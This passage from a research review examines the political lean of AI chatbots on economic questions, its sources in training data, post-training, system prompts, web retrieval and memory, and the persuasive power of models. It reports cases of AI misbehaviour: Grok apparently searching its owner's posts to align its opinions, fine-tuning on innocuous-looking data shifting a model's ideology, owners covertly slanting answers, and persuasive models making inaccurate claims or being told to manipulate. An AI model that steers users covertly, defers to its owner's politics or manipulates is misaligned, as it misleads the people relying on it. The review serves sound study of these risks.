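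The tests of economic judgement by Lee and colleagues and by Gürdal and Torul don't show whether current chatbots lean one way when people ask them everyday questions about the economy. Both took place before the second half of 2026, on models that developers have since replaced, and no newer test of economic policy seems to exist. Researchers also usually reach the models through the access that companies sell to programmers, as Gürdal and Torul did, and the Algorithms+Elections Project warns that the chatbots people use differ substantially from the models reached this way. The format differs too, because tests ask for a plus or minus sign, a vote on a five-point scale or a score out of 100, while a tenant asks why her rent is so high and reads a few paragraphs. Researchers could measure the lean that the claim depends on by asking the current apps ordinary questions about rents, wages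 and tariffs, and recording which explanations come first and which are missing.

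## Where does a lean come from, and can a model's owner change it?

When a tenant asks a chatbot about her rent, the answer depends on the text the model learned from, the replies its developer rewarded, the system prompt, any web pages the chatbot has just fetched, and whatever it has stored about her. Any of these can introduce a lean. The model's owner controls some of them almost completely and shares control of others with publishers, political parties and the user.

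### Training text

If most of the articles a model learns from blame high rents on landlords and only a few blame zoning, landlords will probably come up first in its answers.

The companies behind the most popular chatbots don't publish their training text. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) therefore studied three open models whose text anyone can inspect: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled documents and used other language models to sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about one document in twenty leaned left or right. Among those, in the text used before post-training, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. The true imbalance may be larger, since the classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

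They also asked the models about 239 statements from European voting guides, grouped into eight policy issues. The models generally favoured a larger welfare state and opposed both freer markets and tighter public finances. Across the eight issues, the positions in the training text and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text collections resemble each other even more closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. Each model would probably match another model's training text nearly as well as its own.

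*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) gives better evidence that training text causes the lean. The researchers trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. In conversations with users of different politics, the Wikipedia version adopted left-wing users' positions more readily than right-wing users' positions, as the original model had. The Grokipedia version did the reverse. Only the training text differed between the two versions, so it must have caused the reversal. But each version's training was concentrated on one encyclopedia far more heavily than ordinary training is on any single source, and the researchers did not examine economics separately.

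To change a lean at this stage, an owner would have to choose different text and retrain the model, which is slow and expensive for a large model. People who write about rents online also each contribute a little to the text used to train the next model.

### Post-training

Post-training uses far less text, and the developer chooses the examples or writes the rules for judging replies. Researchers disagree about how much of a lean comes from this stage. OLMo 3's post-training data contained less political material than its earlier training text, but that material was more one-sided, with 4.5 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Yet Ceron and colleagues found that the model's answers favored the same sides before post-training. Post-training seems to have changed how strongly they did so.

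Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached the opposite conclusion about favouritism between countries. They gave seven models short accounts of clashes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They tested each model before and after post-training. Six of the seven were close to neutral before it. Afterwards, all three Western models had moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese models had moved toward it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly neutral to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1.

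With only seven developers, a pattern this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight. Bladon and Bent also concede that the earlier versions may have had preferences that their forced-choice questions didn't reveal. Both studies could still be right. Perhaps most writing about welfare leans one way, while writing about border clashes comes from both sides, so post-training has more influence on which side a model favors.

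In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set, which means they trained it a little further on those examples. The right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday matters such as holidays, while the left-leaning answers moved it to the left. All the answers were factually defensible and passed content moderation, and the model's score on a maths test barely changed. A company that checked only for harmful content and lost ability would therefore have missed the shift.

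Even fine-tuning on balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right, perhaps because the model started left of centre and the balanced examples pulled it toward the middle. Fine-tuning on 62 slanted answers to practical business and finance questions produced similar but weaker shifts. So a firm that fine-tunes a model to be a better financial assistant could accidentally change the model's political lean.

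Outsiders can compare a model before and after post-training only if the developer releases both versions. The owner can see and change everything during post-training, and a few hundred examples may be enough to change the model's lean.

### The system prompt

Changing the system prompt is quicker still. The owner rewrites a few lines of text, and the next conversation starts from the new version.

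The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over several months, as The Decoder describes in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The prompts were therefore an imprecise way to steer Grok. A version that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to ChatGPT's and Gemini's, which suggests that the prompts caused much of the slant.

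A more careful audit, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), traced a lean to one line of the prompt behind X's "Explain this post" button. When a user presses the button, Grok writes three points of context. The researchers rebuilt the feature from its published prompt and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok's points supported the pro-choice posts 35 percent of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time. The researchers estimated the difference at 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

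They then removed each of the prompt's four guidelines in turn. Only the request for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" clearly affected this gap. Removing it eliminated about 20 of the 24 points, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

A platform can therefore shift a lean with a sentence. The one in this audit doesn't mention abortion or favour a side, so whoever wrote it may not have foreseen the result. The audit did not cover economics, and its posts all dated from 2016. The sentence's effect on an answer about rent caps would presumably depend on which view of such caps the model treated as mainstream.

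This prompt was public, but reading it would not have revealed the lean. Tsirtsis and colleagues needed 1,170 of Grok's points to find it. When a company keeps its prompt private, outsiders can still measure the model's answers, but they can't remove lines from the prompt one at a time to see which one causes the lean.

### The web pages a model reads

When a chatbot searches the web, it adds the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. The answer's lean then depends partly on which pages the chatbot can reach.

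For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 requests from invented voters to five models with web search, including two versions of Grok, in the last week before Japan's February 2026 election. Each request gave the voter's gender and region, and most added a view on one of 12 issues. The models had to recommend one of 11 parties. When the voter held left-leaning views, all five models became much more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties took similar positions.

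Two of the issues were economic. A left-leaning view on social insurance raised the Communist Party's share of recommendations by 16 percentage points in the oldest model and by 76 to 96 points in the other four. But a left-leaning view on the consumption tax changed that share by no more than 7 points in either direction.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the general pattern to which sources the models could access. The party runs an open website that carries its own newspaper, while major Japanese news outlets block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. The party's site was among the models' most cited sources, and the models often classified its newspaper as independent journalism. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) goes further, stating that access to sources drove the results.

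The study's checks suggest that web search is only part of the explanation. In March, Miyazaki and Hall ran four of the models again with search turned off, and left-leaning views still made all four more likely to recommend the Communist Party. Compared with the results with search on, the effect was much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but just as strong or slightly stronger in GPT-4o Mini and Grok. Even with search on, Grok relied more on national newspapers than on any other kind of source. Search seems to have strengthened a tendency that some models already had, perhaps because their training text also included the party's open pages.

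Many people outside the AI companies can influence this stage. Newspapers can block access to their articles, and political operations already write pages for chatbots to pick up. A think tank that posts its briefings on rent control for free could shape the answer a tenant gets more than better research behind a paywall.

The owner decides which sites the chatbot may search, but can't be sure of the effect. When Miyazaki and Hall let Grok search X as well as the web, its recommendations moved slightly to the left overall, even though X has a reputation in the United States for leaning right. Users can check the pages if the chatbot links to them. Grok included links in every answer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash included them in about one in a thousand.

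### What the chatbot remembers

Chatbots with memory also add notes from past conversations to the model's input. In the Princeton audit of ChatGPT, memory moved answers toward the user's own side by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The audit included economic questions, such as how tariffs had affected the country and whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most. The researchers never told ChatGPT about the users' politics, so it adjusted its answers based on clues it already had.

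The Algorithms+Elections Project gives two examples in which turning memory on shifted the answer far more than average. The scale runs from 3 points toward the Democrats to 3 points toward the Republicans. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer that favoured the Democrats by 1.5 points with memory off and a neutral one with memory on. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and one at the Democratic end of the scale with memory on.

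Personalisation counteracts a common shift more when it is large relative to the lean that all the answers share. Suppose a model's answers on rents lean toward intervention by 0.2 SD for everyone, and memory then moves each answer 0.1 SD toward the user's side. Left-wing users get answers that lean toward intervention by 0.3 SD, and right-wing users get answers that do so by 0.1 SD. If the two groups are equally large, the average lean is still 0.2 SD, but the groups read different accounts of the same rent increase. If memory moved answers by 0.3 SD instead, right-wing users would get market-oriented answers, and the chatbot could divide opinion rather than move everyone the same way.

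This protection against a common shift is weakest on questions where users' politics are a poor guide to their opinions. A chatbot may infer a user's party from her past conversations but learn nothing about her view of a tax on land values, for example. She would then get much the same answer as everyone else, with whatever lean the model has.

A user can turn memory off, though she would have to ask the same question several times to see a difference this small. The company could measure the difference across millions of accounts. Outside researchers need volunteers to let them run questions through the volunteers' accounts.

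### Accidental and deliberate leans

It is often impossible to tell from a model's answers alone whether its lean is accidental or deliberate. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with the company or with Musk, its owner. The company then added an instruction to the system prompt telling it not to. If that account is right, the model leaned toward its owner's views even though he hadn't asked for that.

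The prompt changes that The New York Times tested were deliberate, as their timing and wording indicate. Musk had publicly complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, and xAI later told the model to be "politically incorrect".

Accidental leans may matter more for a society's consensus than deliberate ones. Companies train their models on similar text, so a lean that models pick up from that text is likely to appear in many of them at once. Deliberate leans depend on what each owner wants, and owners disagree about politics. If one company slants its answers to the left and another to the right, users may end up further apart, but they won't all shift in the same direction.

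### Why an owner might slant economic answers

However, large AI companies all have money at stake in corporate tax, competition law, electricity prices and the rules for building data centres. They could gain from similar answers on these questions, so competition between them would do less to balance a slant. None of the studies described here tested for this. An owner might also act from conviction, or to please a government that regulates the company or buys from it.

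The most ordinary motive for a lean is to keep customers happy. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) studies this in a theoretical model where an AI adviser knows more than the user about some fact that affects her, and its objective combines accuracy with how well off she believes she is. The adviser therefore tilts its advice toward what she would like to be true. A user who understands this can discount the predictable part of the tilt, but she still learns less because the advice responds less to the facts. A user who underestimates the tilt mistakes it for information, and opinions polarise.

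In this model, better-informed people get less tilted advice. The tilt is most harmful when someone's political preferences and beliefs diverge, as with a tenant who wants a rent cap but suspects that it would reduce building. Because the adviser has no political agenda, the model can't predict how far an owner would push one. It suggests that a company competing for satisfied users has a reason to give tenants and landlords different answers, and that a uniform slant would leave users less satisfied overall. Egorov and Sonin derive these results from assumptions about the adviser's aims, and real chatbots may behave differently.

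An owner who slants a model's answers risks exposure and a loss of trust. Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the Japan study and advises Meta, argues in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that AI companies avoid advertising their products as political advisers because a backlash is almost guaranteed. Crude attempts also tend to be easy to notice. Grok praised Hitler after xAI told it to be politically incorrect, and the company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. When Graham and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics, it gave extreme replies to open questions about social groups 28 percent of the time, while the original never did.

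These restraints work only if someone notices the lean. Users won't switch chatbots over a lean they can't see, and journalists are more likely to test a chatbot on abortion or political violence than on land taxes. An owner would risk much less by having a chatbot mention rent caps last, with a short warning, than by having it campaign against them, because no single answer would look wrong.

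## How far can a model that is told to persuade move views on economic policy?

Several research teams have told a model to argue for a position, which a cautious owner would avoid doing. Instructed persuasion of this kind gives a rough upper limit on how much one conversation can change a person's opinion. When a model answers an ordinary question about rents, it has no instruction to persuade, and the reader can stop whenever she likes.

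### Talking people out of economic beliefs

For DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans each discussed with ChatGPT an economic belief that most academic economists reject. The six beliefs were:

- the federal government should cut spending when money is short, as a household does
- rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing
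- an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens
- trade deficits shrink factories and cost jobs
- tax cuts pay for themselves
- buying American-made goods makes the country wealthier

Of the 2,414 people who first answered the questions, 93 percent held at least one of these beliefs with moderate strength or more. The economists' view is market-oriented on rent control but gives government a larger role on borrowing and tax cuts, so the same instruction pushed people in different directions on different topics.

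Participants chose between the belief and an opposing statement, then rated how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 to 4. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave GPT-4.1 the question and the participant's answer. They told it to persuade the participant to adopt the economists' view, using whatever arguments and tone would be most effective, but without inventing evidence. After three rounds of conversation, participants answered the question again. Anyone who now chose the opposing statement scored 0.

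Among participants who had read no warning about the model, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on average, and 34.4 percent reversed their view, meaning they either no longer agreed with the belief at all or chose the opposing statement. Sapienza and Zingales had found that people moved little toward the economists' view when told only that economists agreed.

Views on rent control were about as easy to shift as views on most of the other topics. Only the belief about immigrants and jobs was clearly harder to shift. Among people who started out equally convinced, agreement with that belief ended about 0.3 points higher than agreement with the "Buy American" belief.

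### How much of the change came from the conversation?

The conversation probably didn't cause all of the drop in agreement. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just expressed at least moderate agreement with a belief. Some of them would have given that answer only because of a passing mood, a careless click or a headline they had read that morning. When such people answer again, they tend to move back toward their usual view, which in this group means less agreement. This effect, called regression to the mean, lowers the average even if the conversation has no effect.

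The scoring makes the problem worse, because a participant who wavers between the two statements drops from at least 2 points to 0 by switching to the other one. If one participant in ten would have switched anyway, those switches would account for 0.2 to 0.4 of the 1.20 points.

Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who has just read three rounds of argument against rent control, and is then asked about it again, can guess which answer would count as a success. She might choose it to be polite and still vote for a cap. But this wish to please is unlikely to explain the whole effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of the effect of similar conversations remained months later, when participants had less reason to remember what anyone had wanted from them.

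A control group that doesn't have the persuasive conversation would account for regression to the mean, since both groups would drift back equally. DiGiuseppe and Robison had no such group, because all four of their groups had the conversation. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which studied ordinary use, had a better comparison because its control group chatted with the model about travel.

A small experiment on public spending shows how much a control group can matter. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had one chatbot argue for a smaller US defence budget, another argue for a larger one, and a third stay neutral. Support for defence spending fell by 0.44 points on an eight-point scale after people talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts, but it also fell by 0.25 points after the neutral conversation, and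 the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Only the chatbot that argued for more spending produced a result clearly different from the neutral one's, by 0.43 points.

Even that result is uncertain, because the analysis included only 336 of the 514 people recruited. If people who disliked a chatbot's argument were more likely to quit, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. The paper also reports that chatbots sometimes hardened the views of people who disagreed, but the difference from the neutral chatbot is too small to support that conclusion. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 moved toward higher spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, compared with 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral one.

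### What a warning about bias does

DiGiuseppe and Robison designed their experiment to test warnings, and it had a proper comparison for that purpose. They randomly assigned participants to read one of three messages, or none, before the conversation, so regression to the mean should have been about the same in every group.

The strongest warning described ChatGPT's training data as skewed toward the party the participant opposed. It added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans saw Altman with Nancy Pelosi, and Democrats saw him with Donald Trump. After this warning, agreement with the economic belief fell by 0.86 points instead of 1.20, so the effect was 28 percent smaller, with a plausible range of 16 to 40 percent. After the warning, 22.1 percent of people reversed their view, instead of 34.4 percent.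 A milder version, without Altman, reduced the effect by 23 percent.

The real reduction may have been larger. If 0.3 points of the change would have happened without any argument, the strong warning reduced the rest from 0.90 to 0.56 points, or by 38 percent. But some of the reduction might be because participants were less eager to please after reading that they should be on their guard.

The third message, a general notice that AI systems can be biased and that users should not treat them as a final authority, made no measurable difference. The notice resembles the disclaimers that companies put under their chatbots, so those disclaimers probably offer little protection against a slanted model. People resisted when they had a reason to think that the model was against their own side. In the transcripts, participants who had read the strong warning resisted by writing more and arguing more,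 but were not noticeably more dismissive.

If people didn't suspect that a model leaned one way, they wouldn't put up this extra resistance. But exposing the lean wouldn't end its influence, since more than a fifth of the people who read the strong warning still reversed their view.

### Arguing about a 15-dollar minimum wage

In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le had four models argue against raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). A control group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page instead. Participants strongly favoured the increase at the start, averaging about 4.2 on a five-point scale. The share opposing it was 13.6 percentage points higher among people who had talked with a model than in the control group.

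Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign advertisement would have raised opposition by 5.9 points, but this comparison is less certain. They had meant to show an advertisement in the same experiment, but a technical fault meant participants saw a blank page instead. So they took the 9.7-point effect of an advertisement in an earlier study and reweighted it to match the new participants, whose politics were somewhat different.

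The advertisement did play in the other half of the experiment, which was about college tuition for illegal immigrants. There the models moved opinion by 20.3 points and the advertisement by 13.5, so the models were about one and a half times as persuasive. The unadjusted figures for the minimum wage give nearly the same ratio. The models may have had an advantage partly because participants spent more time with them. The advertisements lasted less than a minute, while participants typically read about 600 words from the chatbot and wrote replies.

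In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with newer models, which argued against each participant's view. The table shows how much each model increased the share of people who agreed with it on the minimum wage, compared with the control group.

| Model | Arguing against the increase (points) | Arguing for the increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.2 | 20.1 |
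| GPT-5 | 14.0 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 13.4 | 15.2 |
| Grok 4 | 10.2 | 13.3 |

There is no good evidence that the models were more persuasive in one direction than the other on the minimum wage. They look slightly more persuasive when they argue for an increase, but those figures have margins of error of about 7 points. When Chen and colleagues instead measured average movement on the five-point scale, all four models moved people further against an increase than for it. The researchers also report that models were more persuasive overall when they argued for the Democratic position, but that result comes mostly from immigration.

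In nearly 5,000 persuasive conversations in the second experiment, a model refused to take its assigned side only once. An owner can apparently use a short instruction to make a model argue against whatever lean it has.

### How the models persuade

The model usually begins a persuasive conversation by asking what the person thinks and why. It then responds to the reason given and asks another question. In one conversation that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a participant objected that cheaper tuition for immigrants would cost taxpayers money and fill up colleges. The model addressed the cost, then the number of places, and then asked what worry remained. Similarly, a model arguing against rent caps with a tenant who wants protection from her landlord might grant that a cap would help her while she stays in her current flat, and then bring up the effect on people still looking for one.

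*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what makes a model persuasive. In the study, models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, including economic ones. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, so a 10-point shift means that average agreement moved by 10 points, not that 10 percent of people changed sides.

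Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved agreement by 8.3 points. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, more than any other strategy. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Giving the model information about the person, such as their initial attitude, age or party, added only about 0.4 points in total.

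In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the role of quantity more directly. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with a model or a human, while a control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The models moved agreement by about 13 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win large bonuses, moved it by 8.3 points, and ordinary people recruited online moved it by 4.7.

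The researchers then limited some of the models to roughly the debaters' typing speed and message length. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models became no more persuasive than coached debaters. Shorter replies also leave out examples and explanations, so this doesn't prove that making fewer claims made the models less persuasive. But human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive.

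Chen and colleagues' results don't fit this account well. They used the same instruction to concentrate on facts and found no overall gain. In the first experiment, opinion on the minimum wage moved 13.9 points with this instruction and 13.3 with a plain instruction to persuade. Across both issues in the second experiment, the instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, and those in which the model bluntly rebutted people were less persuasive.

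One possible explanation is that recent models already supply plenty of facts when told to persuade, so asking for more can displace whatever else was making them persuasive. Chen and colleagues also rated how prominent evidence was in a conversation, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims. Facts seem to be an important part of how models persuade, but adding more doesn't always make a model more persuasive.

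It is harder to show that answering a person's own reasons makes a model more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that conversations about public policy with Google's Gemini 3 Pro changed more minds than cards with one-sided arguments. The study covered 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, across policy, finance and health. But conversations usually contain more material than a card or a short message, so neither comparison isolates the effect of answering a person's reasons.

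Akbulut and colleagues also explicitly told some of the models to manipulate people, for example by using guilt, fear or false urgency. On public policy, these models were no more effective than models given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. An owner who wanted to shift opinion on rent caps would therefore not need such tactics. The effects differed in size between countries, especially between India and the other two, so results from Americans and Britons may not hold elsewhere.

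### Accuracy

Models can persuade without lying, but the most persuasive ones have tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims, mostly with a model that could search the web, and rated 81 percent as accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the combinations of model and instructions they estimated to be most persuasive, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

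The false claims were probably a side effect of producing so many claims. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison told their model to be truthful and it still changed many minds, but they didn't report checking its claims.

Participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. People felt they had learned something just as often from false claims as from true ones. So if a tenant felt she had learned a lot about the housing market from a model, that would be weak evidence that its answer was right.

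### Why everyday use is different

With a proper control group, a single conversation about the minimum wage moved about one person in seven to the model's side. If opinion follows a bell curve and starts out evenly split, that is equivalent to moving everyone by about 0.35 standard deviations, and by more if opinion starts out lopsided. For politics in general, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most persuasive combination they could identify shifted agreement by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. These are limits for the models of 2025, and newer ones may exceed them. They are also averages measured within minutes of a conversation, so they don't show how much of the change lasts.

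It would be a mistake to use any of these figures to calculate how far chatbots shift a whole society's opinion. The models in these experiments argued for one side throughout, whereas a tenant who asks a chatbot why her rent is so high will usually get several explanations, and the lean lies in their order and emphasis. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment and in Chen and colleagues' second one, the model also always argued against what the participant believed. In ordinary use, many people get an answer that already fits their view, so it has little to change.

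The participants were also paid for their attention. Conversations in the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes, a long time to discuss policy with a chatbot. Participants in the 2025 experiments could have left after two exchanges without losing their basic fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so some of them evidently found the discussion interesting. Still, they had signed up for a study, and few people who want to know about rents would read through 37 claims.

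The 200-word message is closer to what the tenant reads above her search results. It appears to have moved agreement by about 7 points, based on the published comparison with conversations. That is a large effect for one short text, but GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 wrote it to persuade.

Changing someone's opinion also doesn't guarantee a change in what they do. A tenant who stops supporting a rent cap after talking to a chatbot might still vote for one. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions, which raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points in the second of two experiments. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight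 ways to get people to sign.

In one respect, the experiments could understate the influence of everyday use. Participants could often tell that the chatbot was arguing for a side, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings show that people push back when they suspect bias. A tenant who thinks she is looking something up has less reason to push back, and she may ask similar questions many times a year. To find out whether that makes up for a weaker argument and less time spent reading, researchers need to test models that nobody has told to persuade.

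## Do models shift views when nobody asks them to persuade, and do people notice?

In studies of models that weren't told to persuade, average opinion has moved slightly or not at all. Opinions move further when people write with a model's suggestions on the screen, and most of those writers don't notice. But in the writing experiments, researchers had secretly instructed the model to favour one side, so its lean was much stronger than the leans that audits find in ordinary answers.

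### Discussing taxes and benefits

For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and to one of 12 topics. Two of the topics, taxes and benefits, were economic. The five tax proposals included a yearly tax on the wealth of the richest Americans and a cut in the corporate rate from 21 to 15 percent. The four benefit proposals included $1,000 a month for every adult and free public college for students who couldn't otherwise afford it.

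Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The only instruction the researchers gave the models was to keep their names and makers secret. The researchers encouraged participants to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner, as they might if they were curious about the subject. Conversations lasted ten minutes on average. A randomly chosen quarter of the participants formed the control group, which talked about travel.

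People who discussed the policies changed their ratings significantly more than the control group did. The six models had similar effects, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have detected only large differences between models.

The researchers pool taxes and benefits with voting, climate and energy in their main results, so the results don't show how far opinion moved on the economic proposals. The experiment was also too small to measure the effect on any single economic proposal precisely. Only about 340 people, including the control group, got the tax topic. If individual ratings typically moved by a point or two between surveys, the margin of error for the effect on one tax proposal would be around 0.4 points.

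### Why a change of 0.94 isn't a shift of 0.94

On these US policy questions, participants' ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points, almost a tenth of the scale. The researchers averaged the size of each change and ignored its direction, so overall opinion may have moved less than this.

Suppose 100 people discuss the wealth tax. Thirty raise their rating by two points, 17 lower it by two points and 53 don't change it. The average size of the changes is 0.94 points, but average support for the tax rises by only 0.26 points. If 24 people had raised their rating by two points and 23 had lowered it by two, the average size would have been the same, but support would have risen by only 0.02 points.

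Many of these changes would have happened without any conversation, because people who rate something from 0 to 10 twice within 15 minutes often give two different numbers. If the changes followed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, their average size regardless of direction would be about 0.95 points, but the net shift would be zero.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) makes a related distinction for citizens who deliberate in groups, measuring separately whether people moved relative to each other, whether the group's views became more spread out, and whether people with extreme views softened them. Two people can swap places on a scale without changing the average or the spread. Many people could therefore change their minds about rent caps every year without changing the consensus.

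### Comparing the chats with citizens' deliberations

There is indirect evidence that the conversations did produce some net shifts. Hewitt and his colleagues chose proposals from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. In a deliberative poll, a representative group of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions experts who disagree and discusses the proposals in small groups. The organisers survey the citizens before and after.

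Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the chatbot conversations. For the US policy questions, chance alone would produce a match this strong about one time in 50. The control group showed no such match, but it was only a third the size of the other group, so a match would have been harder to detect.

Random changes of mind largely cancel out, and there is no reason for the remainder to resemble the results of a poll from years earlier. So the conversations probably moved average opinion on at least some proposals, in the direction people move when they hear more about a subject. Some of that shift is presumably learning. This doesn't settle whether deliberation is the right moral standard for a chatbot's influence.

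However, the match doesn't rule out a common lean. If the models had also raised support for every government programme by 0.2 points, the two sets of changes would still match, because the programmes that gained most in the deliberative polls would still have gained most in the chats. The comparison for taxes and benefits also relies on a single 2019 poll of 523 people.

Disagreement, measured by the standard deviation of people's ratings, fell by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls but rose by 0.11 points after conversations with chatbots. The rise was larger than in the control group, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 times in 100. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls and didn't clearly change after the chatbot conversations.

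The spread of opinions would have shrunk if the chatbots had drawn people toward one shared answer, and stayed the same if they had moved everyone by the same amount in the same direction. These results are therefore weak evidence against the idea that talking to models makes people agree with each other, at least after one conversation. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

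### Reading an accurate summary

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the situation of the tenant who reads an AI summary above her search results without discussing it. In the study, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

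Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher, without telling it to take a side. They also had it write deliberately liberal and conservative versions. All the versions were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

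The average score was 3.47 after the Wikipedia summaries and 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary ones. This difference of 0.14 SD would move between 5 and 6 people in 100 from one side of an evenly split question to the other. The deliberately liberal summaries had about twice the effect of the ordinary ones. The deliberately conservative summaries moved readers about as much as the ordinary ones but in the opposite direction, and this effect was clear only among readers who were already conservative.

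The result for the ordinary summaries is uncertain. If the four groups were about equally large, the plausible range runs from about 0.01 to 0.27 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect in any of the three, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was none. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but these results are still a reason for caution.

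Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline. GPT-4o's account left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, which could be because GPT-4o leaned left, because Wikipedia leaned right on these two events, or both. Shu and colleagues do report that GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests, in a liberal way, even without the instruction to write as a historian.

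Of the experiments on ordinary use, this one comes closest to how a chatbot's answer about rents might shift a reader's views. Every sentence was accurate, the reader had no reason to expect an argument, and few people had firm opinions on the subject. Karell, the senior author, calls the effects "modest" in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, but adds that they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts.

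### Do models pass on their own positions?

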